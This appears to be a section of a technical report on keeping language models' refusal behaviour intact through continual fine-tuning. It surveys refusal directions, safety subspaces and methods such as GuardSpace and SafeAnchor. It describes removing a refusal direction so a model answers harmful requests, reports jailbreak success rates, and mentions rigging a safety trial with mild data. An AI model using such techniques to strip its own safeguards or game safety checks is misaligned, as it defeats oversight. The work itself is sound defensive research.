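Releasing the protection gained 1.5 points on the new tasks. The number of harmful answers doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The fall in the refusal margin (the model's score for refusing minus its score for answering) is a clearer warning, because every request contributes to it, not only the few that fail. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 probe requests per copy. The developer should set the pass mark before seeing the results and repeat the trial with several random seeds and task orders, because two training runs can differ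 by chance.

Passing a trial is evidence that the protection is unnecessary only for changes up to the size the trial produced. For each released direction q, the developer can record how far the layer's response moved during the trial, ‖Wq − W_old q‖, and track it during real training. If the response moved by 0.5 in the trial, the developer should test again or restore the protection before real training moves it by more than 0.5. This check is imperfect because a smaller change of a different kind could do more damage.

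The main weakness of a trial release is that the developer has to guess the future tasks. A protection might survive five simulated tasks but fail on the twelfth real one. Someone who wants to remove the protection could also choose mild training data for the trial.

Testing protections one at a time can also miss combined effects, because two releases may each be harmless alone but destroy a behaviour together. Ten candidate protections can be combined in 1,023 ways, and each combination would require at least one more training run. These runs are expensive for a large model, so the developer can realistically test only the combinations it intends to use. Because a trial has no real users, it also cannot show whether attempts at misuse would return once the model stopped refusing.

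## Whether alignment protections can be told apart from task protections

Trial releases take a lot of resources and miss any behaviour that nobody thought to test. A developer might prefer to exempt alignment protections from the ordinary capacity-recovery procedure, but would need a way to recognise them. If refusal had its own directions in each layer, software could compare every stored vector with those directions and exempt the matches.

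Using geometry to choose which directions to exempt from retirement, merging or compression works only if those directions meet three conditions. They must strongly affect refusal, or the exemption protects vectors that do nothing for it. They must affect only safety, or the exemption also freezes directions that ordinary tasks need. They must keep that role as training continues, or the list of exempt directions goes out of date. Researchers have good evidence for the first condition, but it does not establish the other two.

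### How many directions control refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the activations' component along it makes the model answer harmful ones. This technique, called activation steering, changes the activations while the model runs but not the weights.

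*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) repeated the removal test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model refused 20% of harmful requests, down from 68%, and still refused none of the harmless ones.

Several different directions may each be enough to control refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) steered two models with subspaces of one, two, three and five directions, computed by three methods. For refusal of harmful requests, one direction worked nearly as well as five. But the three methods could produce distinct directions that gave comparable control, so a developer who protected only the direction found by one method might release another that matters just as much.

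They also tested a different kind of refusal by instructing the model to decline every request, even a question about nuclear fission. Five directions were not enough to control this refusal reliably. In the smaller model, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent, so at least some of those directions probably also support ordinary language.

Maskey and colleagues found a related overlap between correct and mistaken refusals. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as translating a sentence about poison gas. The average direction behind these mistaken refusals had a cosine of 0.41 (an angle of about 66°) with the direction behind correct ones, so removing the direction for correct refusals also reduced mistaken refusals, though by less. The mistaken refusals also varied by task. Activations for a wrongly refused translation request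 lay among those for other translation requests, not with those for harmful requests.

Intervening on one kind of refusal can also affect others. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) computed a two-dimensional subspace for each of five categories, including copyright violations, sexual content and deception. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, removing one category's subspace often changed the model's preference for refusing in another category about as much as in the targeted one. The effect of one category on another could be strong while the reverse effect was weak. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, removing the deception subspace affected many categories, whereas removing the sexual content subspace had a more local effect.

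Some of this spillover is unsurprising, because the subspaces they removed included the general choice between refusing and complying. They excluded that shared part when measuring how much the categories overlapped. Overlap helped identify pairs that could affect each other but did not reliably predict the size of the effect. Some pairs with high overlap barely interacted, and some with low overlap interacted strongly. The angle between a category's subspace and the directions behind the final choice to refuse or comply helped explain the difference.

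### Subspaces built for safety

Other researchers have tried to build a better safety subspace instead of looking for one in ordinary activations. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that safety directions are hard to find because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so a single direction mixes several meanings. Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept and has its own direction in the original activation space.

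SAILS selects the features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe responses. It then applies PCA to their directions, keeps enough components to explain a set share of the variance (80% in the experiments), and uses them to initialize a LoRA adapter. On Gemma-2-9B, the trained adapter reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than the rate from training all the weights.

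The paper also proves that a difference between two averages cannot recover the whole subspace if safety needs several directions. The difference is a single vector, so with r directions the error is √(r − 1) however much data the developer collects. The proof that SAILS does better assumes that each concept has its own nearly separate feature and that features unrelated to safety do not differ between safe and unsafe responses. It therefore comes close to assuming that the directions SAILS finds serve only safety. The high safety rate shows that these directions are a good place to start safety training, but they could still serve other tasks.

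Low-rank training is another way to give safety its own directions. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters only on harmful requests paired with safe responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) from 40% to 8%, while scores on general knowledge and mathematics each fell by only about a point. Training all the weights on the same data nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks but lowered the mathematics score by 11 points.

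Mou and colleagues attribute the small losses to the safety update being nearly perpendicular to the directions behind the model's general abilities. To test this, they took the eight strongest input directions of each update and of the original weights, then found the largest cosine between a direction from the update and one from the weights. In the layers with the most overlap, this cosine was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full training. Adapters for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did.

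The adapters' cosines are not far from chance. In a layer 4,096 wide, two random sets of eight directions would have a largest cosine of about 0.04, and the largest across a model's two hundred or so matrices would be about 0.06. Eight directions are also a tiny part of such a layer, and general abilities may depend on many of the others. The contrast with full training is more informative because it shows that different training methods can teach a model to refuse through quite different directions.

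Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, come closest to the protected subspaces in this report. Their method, GuardSpace, runs harmful prompts through an aligned model and records each layer's inputs. It then finds the directions that those inputs do not use, the null space, and builds a projection onto them into the adapter. During later training, the layer computes

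(W′ + BAP)x,

where W′ is the frozen part of the weights, BA is the adapter and P is the projection. If x is one of the recorded inputs, Px is zero, so the adapter cannot change the layer's output for it. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts.

The experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with harmful examples making up 10% of the training data:

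| Version | Unsafe answers to new harmful prompts | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| GuardSpace without the projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace without the special starting point | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection provided nearly all the protection. Increasing the share of harmful training examples to 20% did not weaken it, and 2.4% of answers were unsafe. But with 120 calibration prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

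These are strong results for protecting refusal, but they do not show that the protected directions are specific to safety. The directions that harmful prompts use must include many for ordinary grammar and vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues compared several sources of prompts meant to trigger refusal, and all of them worked, but the comparison did not include a basis computed from harmless prompts. If a basis computed from cooking questions had protected refusal equally well, the directions would almost certainly not be specific to safety.

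### The evidence against a distinct safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested exclusivity directly in five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which refuses harmful requests, and used SVD to find the strongest directions in this alignment update. These directions are the natural candidates for a safety subspace.

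They then fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful exchanges. In the parallel test, they kept only the part of each new update that lay in the candidate subspace and added it to the aligned model. If the subspace were specific to safety, this part should have carried much of the harmful training and little of the mathematics training.

One control used randomly chosen directions from the same SVD, and the other used directions from a random matrix. Keeping a given share of directions preserved about the same share of the update's energy in every case, so any difference in behaviour came from the choice of directions. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions, with the random matrix as the control. Another language model scored harmfulness from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and the table gives the average.

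| Model | Mathematics, before and after full training | Top half | Random half | Harmfulness, before and after full training | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
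| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The top directions carried more of both useful and harmful learning than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions, and that they amplify both kinds of learning equally.

Their figures support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. On average, the top half of the directions carried 47% of the full gain in mathematics, compared with 35% for the random half. For the rise in harmfulness, the shares were 54% and 30%, so the advantage of the top directions was about twice as large for harmful training as for mathematics. Keeping only a quarter of the directions widens the gap further. The comparison is rough because the accuracies are rounded to whole points and the two scales measure different things. Still, the alignment update may lean towards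 safety without being exclusive to it.

In the orthogonal test, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. If harmful learning were concentrated there, harmfulness should have fallen faster than mathematics accuracy. According to the text, removing the top directions reduced accuracy more sharply than removing random ones and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. (The tables for this test have the caption for the parallel test, and their scores rise where the text says they fall, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

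The next experiment looked for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights. For each update, Ponkshe and colleagues took enough leading directions to reach an energy threshold. They measured the overlap between two such subspaces with bases Q₁ and Q₂ as

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. This is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected value is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by d.

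Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had a separate subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. In the layers 70% and 85% of the way through the models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. However, both of those updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings, which favored overlap between them.

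The results for activations were similar. The researchers compared activations from mathematics problems with those from two collections of harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems.

To rule out other explanations, they repeated parts of the work with a different safety-training method and with single layers, and found the same pattern. They also checked that the projections had not damaged the models' general knowledge or made them refuse harmless requests more often.

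A further test tried to separate safety from the rest of alignment by using models trained only on safe responses. These models were not very safe. The Llama-2 version had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official aligned model and 4.27 for the base model. The subspace from that training may therefore contain little of what makes the official model refuse.

### What the negative result leaves open

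The overlap measure can also miss a small safety subspace. If two activation subspaces of 100 directions share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 0.99, yet the remaining direction could control refusal. Refusal may also depend on a direction with too little energy to enter either subspace, and an energy threshold can drop such a direction from a protected basis for the same reason. The results are therefore compatible with the steering experiments. Ponkshe and colleagues agree that a particular model can have directions that strongly affect refusal, but they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace that a developer can edit without affecting other abilities.

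This finding counts against defences that try to remove the harmful part of an update by projecting it away from the alignment directions, and against using those directions to decide which stored vectors belong to safety. But it does not show that protecting shared directions fails to preserve refusal. A harmful request with no exposure keeps its output in that layer even if every protected direction is also used for mathematics. The drawback is that the new task can no longer use those directions.

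In GuardSpace, for example, the projection blocked most of the effect of the harmful examples while the model still learned mathematics, so learning mathematics required other directions in the layer, but those directions did not have to be unrelated to safety. Average accuracy over three models was 54.5% with GuardSpace and 53.3% with ordinary LoRA. The protection therefore did little harm to task performance in these experiments, but each model learned only one task, and a permanent exemption affects every later task. If the exemption covered 1,000 directions in a layer 4,096 wide, the layer would have room for 48 tasks with 64 new directions each, instead of 64 tasks.

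If the weight matrices follow the usual layout, the formulas in Ponkshe and colleagues' paper restrict the output directions of an update. GuardSpace and GPM, however, restrict its input directions. A layer could have input directions that mainly concern harmful requests even if its safety and task updates share output directions, so a test of a GPM basis would have to apply the same controls on the input side.

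Researchers have studied the stability of the refusal direction much less. Kadadekar found that quantised models kept almost the same refusal direction, but quantising does not train a model on new tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that safety may depend on mechanisms that vary between tasks and versions of a model, but they did not track a refusal direction through a sequence of tasks. A developer could track it by recomputing the direction after each task and recording its cosine similarity with the original.

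Protection can itself keep a refusal direction stable. If a basis covers all the inputs that harmful prompts produce in every layer, later training cannot change the activations on those prompts. A refusal direction computed from those prompts and from equally protected harmless ones would then stay the same. This is no longer guaranteed once the developer compresses or merges the basis, which is when a label based on the old direction would be needed most.

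### Labelling by geometry, origin or effect

Besides examining a protection's geometry, a developer can work out what it is for by recording which calibration set produced it, or by testing which behaviours get worse after releasing it.

Suppose a layer has a direction m that responds to questions about drug doses near the toxic range. The model uses m both to give patients correct maximum doses and to recognise and refuse a request for help with poisoning someone, so neither "alignment" nor "task" alone would be a correct label.

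Labelling by geometry compares m with the model's refusal direction. If the cosine between them is 0.5, an angle of 60°, the similarity is far above chance in a wide layer, but the label still depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, the software would class m as a task direction and allow its release. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 would exempt m, but it would also exempt the average direction behind mistaken refusals in Maskey and colleagues' experiment. An even lower cutoff would exempt more directions without showing which of them are necessary for refusal.

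Labelling by origin gives different results depending on how the developer keeps records. If medical training came first and all directions went into GPM's single running list, m would appear only under medicine, because the list would already cover it by the time of safety calibration. With a separate basis for each calibration set, m could correctly appear under both medicine and safety. But directions for ordinary words such as "how" and "much" would also appear under safety, since harmful requests contain those words too, so labelling by origin tends to exempt too much. It can also exempt too little, since m might be missing from the safety basis if none of the harmful prompts involved drugs.

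Labelling by effect requires a trial release of m, here with new medical data. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Test after further training | m protected | m released |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on earlier medical questions | 84% | 79% |
| Refusal of dangerous medical requests | 96% | 82% |
| Refusal of other harmful requests | 97% | 97% |

In this trial, the developer can correctly identify both functions only because dangerous medical requests are scored separately. If those requests were instead 2% of a general set of harmful requests, the overall refusal rate would fall by 0.3 points, and the developer might conclude that m served only medicine.

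The developer could make the same mistake if another direction compensated for the loss of m. The comparable directions that Wang, Miehling and colleagues found might do this.

Testing a thousand directions this way would take at least a thousand training runs. A quicker check, which needs no training, is to remove the activations' component along m while the model runs on the same probe set, as in the steering experiments. This shows what the current model relies on. It cannot show how later updates would change the response to m, so the developer would still need a trial release for any directions it leaves in doubt.

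Sharma and colleagues' results also count against replacing these tests with an easier-to-compute measure of overlap. Origin is a better starting point than geometry for choosing what to test, because it links each direction to actual examples of the behaviour. Effect is the better basis for the label, provided the label can list more than one function.

Even when m is labelled correctly, it is still unclear whether to protect or release it. If doctors lower the recommended maximum dose of a drug, the model may need to change how it uses m to give the new figure. Keeping m protected would hinder that correction, but releasing it could make the model less likely to refuse poisoning requests.

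## Exempting alignment protections from retirement

An exemption settles the conflict over m in advance by keeping m protected, however much the medical task would gain from releasing it. The developer still has to decide what the exemption holds fixed, such as particular vectors, the number of protected vectors, or the behaviour they support.

### Four designs

In a fixed reserve, the developer computes a set of directions from safety data once and never changes it. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) does this much as GuardSpace does, using a fixed projection computed from each layer's inputs on harmful prompts.

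Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, protect individual entries of a transformed weight matrix rather than whole directions. Their method, WSR-Tune, takes the SVD of a layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then rewrites the weight matrix W as WU, where the columns of U are the singular directions. Each entry of WU is one output unit's response to one direction. WSR-Tune freezes the 10% of entries to which the loss on safety data is most sensitive and trains the rest.

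They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, then attacked it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. After ordinary training, 20.8% of attacks succeeded on average, and mathematics accuracy was 41.2%. WSR-Tune reduced these figures to 6.9% and 39.0%, while freezing the most sensitive entries of the original matrix W reduced them to 9.2% and 40.4%. Most of the safety benefit therefore came from choosing sensitive weights to freeze. The new coordinates lowered attack success by a further 2.3 percentage points and accuracy by a further 1.4.

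A minimum rank guarantees a number of protected directions but doesn't specify which ones, so an update could replace every protected vector and still satisfy the rule. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) protects exactly k directions per layer in guard models, which classify messages as harmful or harmless, and keeps the chosen vectors fixed. To choose them, it multiplies the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations by five before taking the SVD, so that this difference dominates the leading directions.

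A third design penalizes changes along alignment directions more heavily. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the loss for changes along sensitive directions. In its example, one direction has a sensitivity of 9 and another of 1, so the same change is penalized nine times as much along the first. Das, Borah and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of alignment than with ordinary training. However, training will still change the weights along these directions when doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. They also compute sensitivity from the task loss, and only afterwards check that changes along the most sensitive directions reduce refusals.

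The fourth design keeps alignment protections in a separate basis with its own threshold and update rule. Ordinary capacity recovery never changes this basis, but the update rule may.

### What a reserve costs

Exempting s directions in a layer of width d leaves d − s for everything else, and the reserve may grow as developers learn of new hazards and revise what a model should refuse. Suppose a layer 4,096 wide starts with 256 exempt directions, each safety update adds 64 more, and each ordinary task needs 64:

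| Safety updates | Exempt directions | Share of the layer | Tasks that fit in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 6% | 60 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 25% | 48 |
| 28 | 2,048 | 50% | 32 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 100% | 0 |

The last column assumes that the developer has retired all earlier task protections. Retirement can recover capacity only from those, so the exempt share never falls. If half of each update's directions were already exempt, the reserve would take twice as many updates to reach the size shown in each row. A cap on the exempt share would stop its growth, but the developer would then have to merge or truncate safety protections to fit them under the cap.

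While the developer retires nothing, the exemption itself is free, because a method such as GPM would have kept those directions closed anyway.

The number of exempt directions is a poor guide to how much exempting them reduces performance. When Kim and colleagues raised the frozen share from 1% to 20%, mathematics accuracy stayed between 38.4% and 39.9% with no steady trend. The strictest version of *SafeAnchor* blocked only about eight directions in each 131,072-parameter adapter, yet the average score on new domains fell from 62.7 to 58.3, evidently because those directions also mattered a great deal to the new domains.

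### SafeAnchor

*SafeAnchor* is the closest worked example of a separate safety basis in a long sequence of tasks. Its main experiments used rank-16 LoRA adapters to train Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code.

Before training on the first domain, the trainer takes 500 safety examples, which include harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example, the trainer computes the gradient g of the log-probability of the recorded answer with respect to the adapter's parameters. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over these examples. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the average squared gradient along that direction. The trainer keeps the leading eigenvectors, about eight per layer, whose eigenvalues make up 90% of the total.

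Random training data gave a nearly flat spectrum, so the safety examples concentrate their gradients in a few directions. These directions may not be specific to safety, because part of the calibration set consists of helpful answers to harmless requests.

During training on a new domain, projection removes the part of each gradient that lies in the safety basis. The trainer then adds back a share of that part,

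α = max(0, 1 − λ · tr(F)),

where tr(F) is the sum of the layer's eigenvalues and λ is 0.5. A layer with a sum of 0.4 gets 80% back, while a layer with a sum of 2 or more gets nothing. A further term in the loss penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples, and its gradient bypasses the projection.

After each domain, the trainer tests the model on a probe set of 200 harmful requests and uses a second model to judge whether it refused. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, the trainer runs 200 steps of replay on safety examples mixed with data from the current domain. The trainer then computes a new safety basis from the changed model, stacks it with the old one, and truncates the result at 90%.

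The safety score below is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and an inverted bias score, over five runs with Llama. SafeGrad, an earlier method, removes the part of a task gradient that conflicts with safety.

| Method | Original model | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
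| 10% safety examples in the data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After training on three domains, SafeAnchor scored 61.4 on the new domains, only 1.3 points below ordinary LoRA. On Mistral, safety fell from 88.7 to 82.6, compared with 39.2 for ordinary LoRA. Domain order made little difference, with final scores on Llama between 83.9 and 85.2 for all six orders.

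O-LoRA reached only 48.7 on Llama after three domains. It keeps the adapters for different tasks apart, but the original refusal training is in the base model, so protecting past tasks did little to preserve that earlier alignment.

SafeAnchor slowed the decline but did not stop it. The score fell by about two points per domain, and at that rate it would drop below 70 after eleven domains. The refusal rate could also have fallen more than the average. If truthfulness and bias had not changed, a 6.2-point fall in the average would mean an 18.6-point fall in the refusal rate.

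The monitoring results are hard to reconcile with the safety scores. According to an appendix, replay starts when the score falls below 86.8, which is 95% of the original 91.4, and it brought every run that fell below that threshold back above it. But the five runs average 85.2, so they cannot all have ended above 86.8. The trigger probably used the refusal rate on the 200 probes, as the description of the method states. If so, restoring that rate did not keep the overall score within 5% of the original. The probe set is also too small to detect failures on individual hazards. If five of the 200 requests concerned one hazard, the model could stop refusing all five without triggering replay.

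The ablation shows what each part contributed on Llama over three domains:

| Version | Safety score | Score on new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Projection with part of the gradient added back | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| The same, with the penalty on changed answers | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full SafeAnchor, with monitoring and replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |
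| Full SafeAnchor without updates to the basis | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Projection accounts for most of the gain. Surprisingly, relaxing it improved safety as well as performance on new domains. One possible reason is that strict projection forces the model to learn a task through directions the task uses only weakly, which requires larger changes to the weights.

A stricter energy threshold improved safety but increasingly reduced performance on new domains. Raising it from 80% to 90% improved the safety score from 82.8 to 85.2 and lowered the score on new domains from 62.0 to 61.4. Raising it further to 95% added only 0.7 points of safety and lowered the score on new domains by another 1.6 points.

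These results come from one preprint, which tested two 7-billion-parameter models on at most five domains. The paper acknowledges that longer sequences could eventually use up the open directions, although it found no sign of this after five domains.

### Frozen and updated exemptions

An exempted subspace that is kept fixed goes out of date as the model changes. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recomputed the refusal direction while training three language models on reasoning and general dialogue. In all three, the direction rotated away from its original orientation throughout training, most sharply in the first of ten epochs, and it consistently drifted strongly in the deeper layers.

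Their remedy penalises changes in how far each training example's activations extend along the original refusal direction. A weak penalty reduced the drift and the loss of safety without hurting the new task. A penalty about ten times stronger improved safety further but reduced the model's gains from training. They then applied a strong penalty only at the start of training, when the direction moves fastest.

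In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to distrust fixed protections. They assume that alignment depends on a small set of sensitive directions and that training on an unrelated task starts out perpendicular to them. If the new task's loss has a certain kind of curvature, training still bends towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them then grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and damage at least as fast as the fourth power, so doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound on damage by 16. They conclude that null-space projection addresses only the initial state of a problem that changes during training.

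The theorem does not quite support that conclusion. It describes training that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions and is unconstrained after that. If a trainer projects every update out of a fixed subspace, there is no movement within that subspace, whatever the curvature of the loss. But other weights can still change and make new directions sensitive, which is the main weakness of a frozen basis.

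LoRA adds another source of staleness, because the same step in B changes the weights differently once A has changed. A basis vector stored in the adapter's parameters can therefore stop representing the weight change it was meant to block.

In *SafeAnchor*, leaving the basis frozen lowered the final safety score by 5.1 points. The frozen version still kept 88% of the full method's advantage over ordinary LoRA, so a stale basis was a modest problem over three domains.

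Updating a protected direction also has risks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried recomputing the refusal direction during training, but the recomputed directions were very unstable and often failed to control refusal in steering tests. Its method therefore uses one direction computed in advance.

Updating an exempt subspace also subjects it to the merging and truncation it was supposed to be exempt from. *SafeAnchor* acknowledges that truncating the merged basis may discard old safety directions. Truncation favours directions that the old and new bases share, so it can drop an early direction either because the changed model no longer depends on it or because the latest 500 gradients happened not to reveal that it still does.

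The paper's Appendix D reports how far the basis moved. The average cosine between matching directions was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 from one stage to the next, and 0.82 from the original model to the end of the third domain. Two random subspaces would have scored 0.006, so the basis clearly did not move at random. Still, a cosine of 0.82 means that roughly 30% of the energy along the original directions had lost protection after three domains. The importance of that loss depends on whether the model still used those parts of the original directions for refusal, which cannot be determined from the angles.

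Some of the reported stability may also come from the merging itself. The appendix uses the symbol for the merged basis, and merging pulls each new basis towards the previous one. The number of directions, which stayed at about eight throughout, is better evidence of stability. Eight merged vectors can hold 90% of the energy of two eight-vector bases only if the old and new directions have an average cosine of at least 0.8, so the raw safety directions must have stayed fairly close from one domain to the next. At an average cosine of 0.8, however, each merge could still remove a tenth of the energy along the old directions.

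SafeAnchor could avoid the loss by never truncating. With eight new vectors per domain, the basis would hold at most 48 after five domains, which is tiny compared with 131,072 parameters. The effect on new learning could be much larger, since the first eight alone lowered performance by 4.4 points under strict projection. For a basis of activations with hundreds of safety directions, keeping every version would make the reserved space grow again, as in the earlier table. A developer could also freeze the original basis and truncate only the later additions. This protects the earliest safety directions permanently, including any that the model has stopped using.

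SafeAnchor's penalty on changed answers has a similar problem because its reference moves. It compares the model with its state after the previous domain, so each domain can weaken the reference used for the next. Comparing with the original model would prevent this, but only while the original answers remain right.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes selecting the training data instead. It argues that a method for long sequences should work without carefully chosen safety examples at each step. But SafeAnchor needs such examples to recompute the basis and run replay.

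### The case against permanence

A permanent exemption also protects the model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly refuses to translate a sentence about poison gas. If 90% of the request's input energy lies in a basis computed from harmful requests, projection leaves only 10% of the energy of any gradient that would correct the refusal. The developer can try to correct it through the remaining directions, but that requires larger weights and may disturb other outputs. If the calibration set contains a mistaken refusal, the exemption preserves it by design.

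Exempting fewer directions from retirement would make mistaken refusals easier to correct. In the experiment by Maskey and colleagues, the directions behind correct and mistaken refusals overlapped only partly, so protecting only the direction behind correct refusals would leave 83% of the energy along the other open to correction. However, protecting a single direction preserves far less of how the model processes a harmful request than protecting a basis of the layer's inputs does.

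The same obstacle limits repairs. SafeAnchor's replay uses projected gradients, so when refusals decline, the trainer tries to restore them while blocking most changes along the directions that matter most for refusal. This is sensible if the damage lies in other directions, but if the exempt directions themselves need correcting, replay can barely change them.

Protections for other abilities can also hinder later safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat general abilities as the old task and safety as the new one. They aim to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities during safety training. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It computes one gradient from a small batch of each set, makes the two gradients perpendicular,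 and removes both directions from every safety gradient. It recomputes these directions every 30 steps in supervised training and every five steps in preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The table shows results for supervised training on safety data followed by preference training. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original, ordinary training, OGPSA | Llama-3.1-8B: original, ordinary training, OGPSA |
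|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| Refusal of toxic requests | 16.0, 65.8, 63.6 | 15.8, 59.4, 45.8 |
| Following instructions | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |

OGPSA prevented much of the damage to other abilities. On Qwen, it hardly reduced safety. On Llama, the refusal rate for toxic requests was 13.6 points lower than after ordinary safety training, although OGPSA protected only two directions. Llama's refusal rate for requests based on stereotypes fell to 72.6% with ordinary training, but only to 88.1% with OGPSA.

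Sun and colleagues summarise ten tests in an average gain, which rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. They rightly caution against relying on this number alone. Averaging the percentage changes from the original model's scores reproduces it, so a small change in a very low score counts heavily. The factual questions contribute 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained on Qwen. On Llama they contribute 15.8 points, more than the whole gain of 13.2, so the other nine tests were slightly worse on average.

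Freezing OGPSA's two directions would have been a poor choice. In preference training on Qwen, a basis that the trainer never recomputed left factual accuracy at 1.5%, about the same as with no protection (1.6%). Recomputing the basis every five steps raised factual accuracy to 3.4% and resistance to jailbreaks from 65.1% to 72.6%, but lowered general knowledge from 74.9% to 72.8%. A basis built from small-batch gradients probably goes out of date faster than one built from activations, so the result may not apply to GPM. Still, a permanent exemption for old abilities could restrict safety training long after it had stopped protecting some of them.

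*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), which also confines safety training to directions that general abilities do not use, argues that the projected gradient still improves safety. If g is the safety gradient and P the projection onto the open directions, a small step of size η lowers the safety loss by about η‖Pg‖², which is never negative. This is correct, but the improvement can be very small. If projection removes 99% of the gradient's squared norm, the step lowers the loss by only about 1% as much as it would without projection. If the correction lies entirely in protected directions, the model learns nothing from it.

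Exempting alignment protections from ordinary capacity recovery need not prevent developers from deliberately correcting them. For the poison-gas translation, the developer could allow updates along the exempt directions for one short training run, while keeping other protections in force. The training data would combine harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with harmful requests and their original refusals. The developer would then test the model on a separate probe set containing both kinds of request. If the model passed, the developer would recompute the safety basis, and otherwise restore the saved weights. This procedure would not be allowed just to free capacity for a new task.

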